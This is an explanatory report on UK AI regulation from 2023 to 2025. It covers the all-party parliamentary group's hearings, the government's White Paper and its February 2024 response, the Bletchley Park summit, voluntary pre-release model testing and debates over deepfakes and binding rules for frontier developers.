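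Leslie went further and proposed making the producers of large base models legally responsible for the models' outputs and impacts. He objected that the White Paper treated the private sector as a single block, even though small firms depend on a few companies that control the data, computing power and software. He compared these companies to public utilities, on which English common law has long placed special duties, such as serving everyone fairly and at a reasonable price.

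This partly answers Soral's worry about regulatory capture. Strict rules for everyone favour large companies, which can afford to comply, but rules that apply only to the largest developers would spare their smaller rivals. The large companies would still lobby over the details, but they could also lobby a dozen separate regulators, some of which would have less expertise to resist them.

### The poll

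In the poll before the meeting, 57 per cent of respondents said the White Paper should give priority to public trust. Easier innovation and ethical considerations got 21 per cent each. Increasing public trust was one of the White Paper's three stated objectives, so the result was little evidence of opposition to the government. The secretariat had put "minimal regulation" in brackets after the option about reducing regulatory uncertainty. Minimal regulation and reduced uncertainty are different things, since on Taylor's account vagueness caused uncertainty, and a clearer rule might reduce it.

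Respondents split evenly on whether the White Paper's "focus on weak regulation" would make Britain more competitive, with 29 per cent strongly on each side. The wording was loaded, and people who disagreed may have thought that weak regulation would do no good or, like Camrose, that the regulation wasn't weak. The even split is therefore weak evidence of what respondents thought about either question. On the more neutral question of whether the White Paper struck the right balance between risk and opportunity, 54 per cent agreed.

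### What the summary left out

The secretariat's summary of the June meeting is blander than the transcripts. It correctly reports that Walker saw the White Paper as a positive starting point, but omits his remark that it was behind the debate on foundation models. It presents Soral as a firm supporter without mentioning his colleagues' warning that regulators would not coordinate unless the law required it. It includes Taylor's prediction that the plan would fail, but not the phrase "worse than useless". It also leaves out Leslie's survey figure and his proposal on legal responsibility.

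The passages left out of the summary matter because two of them came from supporters of the plan. Someone who read only the summary would think that industry was content and that the pressure for legislation came from research institutes.

The six recommendations are less bland. They include adequate funding for regulators, aligned international standards, "robust regulatory measures" for commercial AI such as ChatGPT, and turning the principles into "enforceable laws". Several witnesses had not asked for such laws, and Taylor thought them premature. The recommendations do not specify whether the laws should bind regulators, companies or both, and they do not mention a dedicated regulator.

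### The response of February 2024, and since

Ministers replied to the consultation on 6 February 2024 in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). On the four disputed points, the position changed as follows:

| Question | March 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on regulators | Expected later, unless unnecessary | Not yet, but under review |
| Gaps between regulators | A central team to look for them | Team recruited, with a review of regulators' powers and remits to follow |
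| Money for regulators | Existing resources | £10 million for skills and tools |
| Developers of foundation models | Too early for specific rules | A case for binding rules in future |

Many respondents to the consultation had seen benefits in a legal duty. The government still preferred the flexibility of not having one, and said its decision would depend partly on regulators' plans. It asked several regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April, including an assessment of whether they had the skills they needed. It also promised a steering committee of officials and regulators by spring.

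Taylor's complaint about generalist civil servants had lost some of its force. The department had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the new AI Safety Institute. The risk team included specialists in data science, engineering, economics and law.

His complaint about money still applied. The £10 million was for all regulators combined, and was an eighth of what the government announced the same day for nine AI research hubs. According to APPG AI, Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant, one of the group's sponsors, asked later that month whether publicly funded regulators could keep up with private companies. In May 2024 the Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

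The Labour government elected that July kept the sector-based approach. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 again recommended funding regulators to build their AI skills, which suggests that the first £10 million had not solved the problem. By the end of 2025 Parliament had not imposed the duty on regulators that ministers had expected in 2023, or created a general AI regulator.

The law on automated decisions moved away from what Bennett wanted. The bill she had criticised fell at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the same rules. Companies now have more freedom to let software make important decisions alone, provided people can find out about a decision, contest it and ask for a human to step in. A rejected job applicant can use those safeguards, but must still rely on the general equality and data protection regulators to enforce the law.

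## Frontier risk, the Bletchley summit and binding rules for developers

The group heard very little in 2023 about extreme risks, such as AI helping someone to build a biological weapon or people losing control of AI systems. Two witnesses and one written submission mentioned them briefly in May and June. The government and the Commons science committee discussed them in much more depth that autumn.

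### What the group heard in May and June

In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Baroness Shields raised the idea of a pause on 15 May. According to APPG AI's transcript, she said that when experts and early pioneers talked of pausing, "we have to stop and contemplate what the response of governments must be", but she did not ask for a pause herself. She wanted countries to agree a common framework of rules, and suggested working through bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, where she had represented Britain. The secretariat's summary omits the talk of a pause and reports that the ease of using the models "excites her".

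At the same meeting, Vivienne Artz said that AI crosses borders, so Britain could pass whatever laws it liked, "and good luck enforcing that elsewhere". This is only partly right, because a country can bar a company from selling to its citizens. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU or the United States, so companies would have less to lose by being barred, and Britain could not stop a company from building a dangerous model abroad.

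The Institute of Directors went furthest, justifying its call for a dedicated regulator in its written evidence for the June meeting by describing AI as "cited by world AI leaders as holding the potential to threaten humanity". It may have had in mind a statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a fortnight earlier, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The institute did not describe the threat or explain what the regulator should do about it. Most of its evidence dealt with company boards, investment and legal clarity.

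In June, Antony Walker of techUK said that arguments about deepfakes and biased data had become mixed up with arguments about human survival. According to APPG AI's transcript, he asked ministers to separate the immediate challenges from the medium-term ones, and both from "longer-term, potentially hypothetical, but incredibly serious challenges". Separating them this way would help ministers assign each risk to a suitable body, but it depends on knowing roughly when each risk will arrive, and people disagreed about that.

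Walker welcomed the Prime Minister's plan for a summit but said academics and civil society had to be there too, because governments that talked only to industry would lack the expertise to make progress. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute added that Britain could not credibly lead the world on AI without trustworthy regulation at home.

### Present harms or frontier models first?

Most of the group's witnesses were more worried about existing harms. Bennett spoke of "urgent risks" from general-purpose AI, but her examples were models that confidently state falsehoods and people who use them to spread misinformation. Daniel Hulme of Satalia listed a "post-truth" world, environmental damage and surveillance.

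In February 2024, David Leslie told the group that the debate had narrowed to AI safety over the previous six months. He thought Britain could lose its lead in the wider field of responsible AI as a result. Britain had invested in that field seven or eight years earlier, and the British Standards Institution had drafted an ethics standard for robots in 2016.

Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, made the case for urgency in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024, or $600 million to $6 billion. More investment generally produced more capable models, he said, but even their makers could not predict what a particular model could do. By default, a very broad range of people would have access to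 it, including some who wished Britain harm.

Clifford argued against leaving the testing to companies because they lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats and would be under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, but each further month of testing would now keep a product from customers.

He conceded that the risk from existing models was relatively low. His argument depends on the next models being much more capable, which he could not prove in advance. It is still a good argument for testing, because a government that waits for proof of danger may get it only after the model's release, but it is weaker as an argument for restricting models that have passed their tests.

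Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because 2024 was only weeks away. The two camps also disagreed less about remedies than about priorities. Bennett and Leslie wanted obligations on the companies that build the largest models, and Clifford wanted the state to test those companies' models. If developers have to open their models to inspectors, the inspectors can check for bias as well as for help with weapons.

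### What the summit agreed

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They also discussed bias, elections and inequality, and disagreed about which risks to prioritise.

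The summit had four main results:

| Result | What it provided | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | A shared statement on frontier AI and its risks by 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Created no formal obligations |
| "State of the Science" report | A review of the evidence, chaired by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio | No new research or policy recommendations |
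| Testing agreement | A promise by nine companies to let governments test their next models before release | Companies could withdraw |
| AI Safety Institute | A British public body to test models and study safety, with £100 million over two financial years | Relied on companies for access |

China signed the declaration but did not join the testing agreement. Clifford told the committee that this had always been the plan, because the tests involved national security and Chinese companies did not serve Western customers.

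Clifford said the institute needed access to models in whatever form the public would have. It did not ask for their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Officials would test a chatbot if that was the only way people could use the model, or the whole model if the company planned to publish it. This is a sensible minimum, but testing a chatbot would not show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

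Some participants wanted to go further. One suggestion was that governments should presume certain models dangerous until their makers proved them safe, and another was to test models during training as well as before release. Several participants also thought the voluntary commitments would need a legal basis "in due course".

The government partly followed Walker's advice. Academics and civil society groups attended, and techUK was among the hosts of the discussions beforehand. The Labour MP Dawn Butler told the committee that some organisations had felt left out, but the senior official Emran Mian replied that the press had "massively oversold" the split between civil society and technical experts.

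The group's published record for 2023 contains no session on the Bletchley summit and no statement about it, though its officers could have met privately or held an event that nobody wrote up.

### What the officers asked on the select committee

Stephen Metcalfe and Butler questioned Clifford and Mian on 8 November as members of the committee, not on behalf of the group. Butler was a vice-chair of the group by the following February.

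Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the government's own tests and pass the information on to someone dangerous. Clifford said ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next, and the companies had agreed not to use officials' inputs in later versions. The harder problem was fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model further on specialised data. Most fine-tuning is harmless, but a malicious user could do it too, so he said officials should also test fine-tuned versions of any model whose maker allowed fine-tuning.

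Metcalfe was cautious about legislation. He cited Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told the committee that almost all the necessary regulation already existed, and said that AI was a tool, "a means to an end". Mian defended the decision not to legislate, but told the committee that although existing regulators could deal with AI's uses, "the gap has been on the safety side". The institute was meant to fill this gap, but it had no legal power to demand a model.

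In answer to Butler's questions, Clifford said that the Bletchley declaration was not a treaty and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed that they had agreed in good faith.

She also asked whether the main players understood that bias was a risk. Clifford described a demonstration from the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. He said that whether to call this a safety problem was "semantics", but that most people in the room thought it had to be dealt with in the next generation of models.

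The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the King's Speech, delivered the day before the hearing, did not include one. Mian confirmed that ministers had no plans to legislate and said that regulators had not shown that they lacked powers. The chair, Greg Clark, thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them needed even a small change. He added that the speech set out the last legislative programme before an election, so the next chance to legislate might not come until 2025.

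Metcalfe finished by asking whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought this extremely unlikely and said that someone killed by a robot would not care whether it was conscious. He added that some very intelligent people in the field considered human-level AI possible within the decade.

### The minister meets the group, February 2024

The group discussed binding rules with Saqib Bhatti, the minister for technology and the digital economy, on 26 February 2024, nearly three weeks after the government's written response to the White Paper consultation. Bhatti said that legislation for highly capable AI would be necessary "at some point". Companies were cooperating voluntarily for now, and he said this was working. He did not say how many models the institute had tested or what it had found, and said there were limits on what he could disclose.

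For commercial reasons, Zoe Webster of BT wanted the government to make the Bletchley commitments mandatory "sooner rather than later". As in May, she spoke for companies that build on other companies' models. She was shocked that so many suppliers could not answer basic questions about their own systems, and thought smaller buyers would find it even harder to get answers. She supported mandatory reporting and "model cards", standard summaries of what a model does and how its makers tested it.

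She also wanted developers and the businesses using their models to be required to report incidents. The delivery company DPD's chatbot had sworn at a customer and criticised the company, and Air Canada's chatbot had misstated the airline's policy. Such cases made businesses nervous, so they kept AI for internal work, where the public would not hear about failures. If they had to report those failures, others could avoid repeating them. This argument is strong because it does not depend on any view of extreme risk.

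APPG AI's transcript of her proposal has "instant reporting" where she evidently meant "incident reporting". According to a summary in the margin, she wanted the commitments to be mandatory "for regulators", but it was companies that had promised to submit their models for testing.

Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant doubted that regulators could keep pace with private companies, but he was more interested in adoption. He wanted the government to lead by using AI in public services, with help from the private sector, and asked, "Can we do more than guidance?" Bhatti answered him and Webster together, speaking about technical standards, bias and training courses, but he did not address making the commitments mandatory.

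Lord Clement-Jones then pressed Bhatti on how standards for testing, risk management and audit could work unless the government mandated them "in some shape or form", and how a voluntary system could work if regulators had no real power to enforce it. Bhatti replied that binding measures would come, but that introducing them now would "risk derailing" progress. He said that DeepMind supported the government's approach, and that a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the EU's AI Act had told him Britain had got it right.

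A developer's praise is weak evidence that binding rules are unnecessary, because the developer would have to obey them. The European politician's view is stronger evidence, but Bhatti did not say which part of the British approach the politician meant.

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which by then had a seat on the group's advisory board, asked to hear what regulation would look like, rather than hear again when it would come. Bhatti referred him to the written response and added that someone would have to make a "critical judgment" when a model failed its tests, and that the government would "not stand idly by" if developers left the voluntary process.

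This left out most of what Parliament would need to decide, including which models a law covered, who set the tests and whether a failed test could stop a release. The warning was also weaker than it sounded, because Clark had already pointed out how little time was left to legislate before the election.

The other questions covered a wide range of subjects:

| Questioner | Subject | Bhatti's answer |
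|---|---|---|
| Dean Russell MP | Use of people's data and creative work to train AI | Talks on a voluntary copyright code had failed, and an update would follow |
| Dean Russell MP | Who is liable when someone uses AI for fraud or to affect an election | Work was continuing under the Online Safety Act |
| Stephen Metcalfe MP | Whether some body should check that information is what it seems | Social media companies should act without waiting for laws |
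| Lord Taylor of Warwick | Bias against minority groups | Testers considered bias, and he wanted to hear from those affected |
| Sarah Reynolds, EY Law | Compensation for people harmed by AI products | Discussions were continuing |

Bhatti defended voluntary agreements with AI companies but also reported, in the answer on copyright, that a separate attempt to reach one had collapsed. The cases differ because safety testing costs a developer much less than paying for its training data might. Still, the collapse suggests that voluntary agreements are least likely where companies have most to lose.

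Bhatti also said that disinformation was probably a greater threat than the general challenges more advanced language models might pose. This was a surprising view from a government that had just held a summit on those models. Leslie asked for strict rules on transparency and accountability within companies, which he thought would not restrict technical innovation. Bhatti declined to rank any of the White Paper's principles above the others.

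### Deepfakes again, March 2024

Anderljung returned on 26 March, this time to speak about elections, and his evidence appears in APPG AI's *Citizen Participation in AI! Navigating Disinformation and Deep Fakes* (2024). He described the advanced AI that his organisation studies as "systems such as GPT-5, -6, and -7", but did not mention catastrophic risks.

Anderljung doubted a single fake would change many votes, because people believe content when they trust its source or already agree with it. No major news outlet had treated a fake recording of Keir Starmer abusing his staff as real. Some people thought deepfakes had decided Slovakia's election, but Anderljung pointed out that both the parties now in government and their Progressive rivals had done better than the polls predicted. He was more worried about close elections, false messages about polling stations and chatbots that win people's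 trust over time.

Carl Miller of the think tank Demos shared the last of these concerns, which he called the "weaponisation of friendship". An automated companion could ask about someone's day for months before mentioning politics. He admitted he had no idea how to detect such an operation.

The Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017 and about 400 staff. Sophie Murphy Byrne of Logically, a company that sells tools against disinformation, said that AI could now do the same for under $1,000. She was comparing a whole organisation's budget with the cost of running some software, so the comparison doesn't show that persuading people has become cheap, only that producing content has.

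Anderljung wanted developers to test how persuasive and realistic their models' output could be, and to match safeguards to the results, for example by making election-related fakes harder to produce or adding watermarks. The summit had adopted the same method for weapons and cyber-attacks. The secretariat added in its summary that governments may have to make developers act, but the transcript of his evidence does not include that point. Gina Neff of Cambridge University proposed a voluntary code for political campaigns and mandatory access to platforms' data for researchers.

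### Promises of a law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but named no bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said legislation the following year would give the voluntary testing agreements legal force, which was close to what Webster had requested. In June 2025 the press reported that ministers had delayed legislation in favour of a broader bill in a later session. They had not published a bill by the end of that year.

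Two peers had introduced AI bills, but neither focused mainly on frontier models or would have required companies to submit new models for safety testing. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, proposed an AI authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps between them. Lord Clement-Jones's 2024 bill dealt with public authorities that use algorithms to make decisions. Leslie had praised an earlier version to the group for requiring these authorities to assess a system's impact before using it.

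In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of voluntary pre-release tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This supports Bhatti's claim that the voluntary approach could work, at least for companies that chose to take part.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias, the subject of the demonstration that Clifford had described to Butler. The parliamentary group turned towards frontier AI with its new advisers and the agenda for its first meeting of 2026. These choices show interest in the subject, but not whether the group thinks the law should require developers to submit their models for testing.
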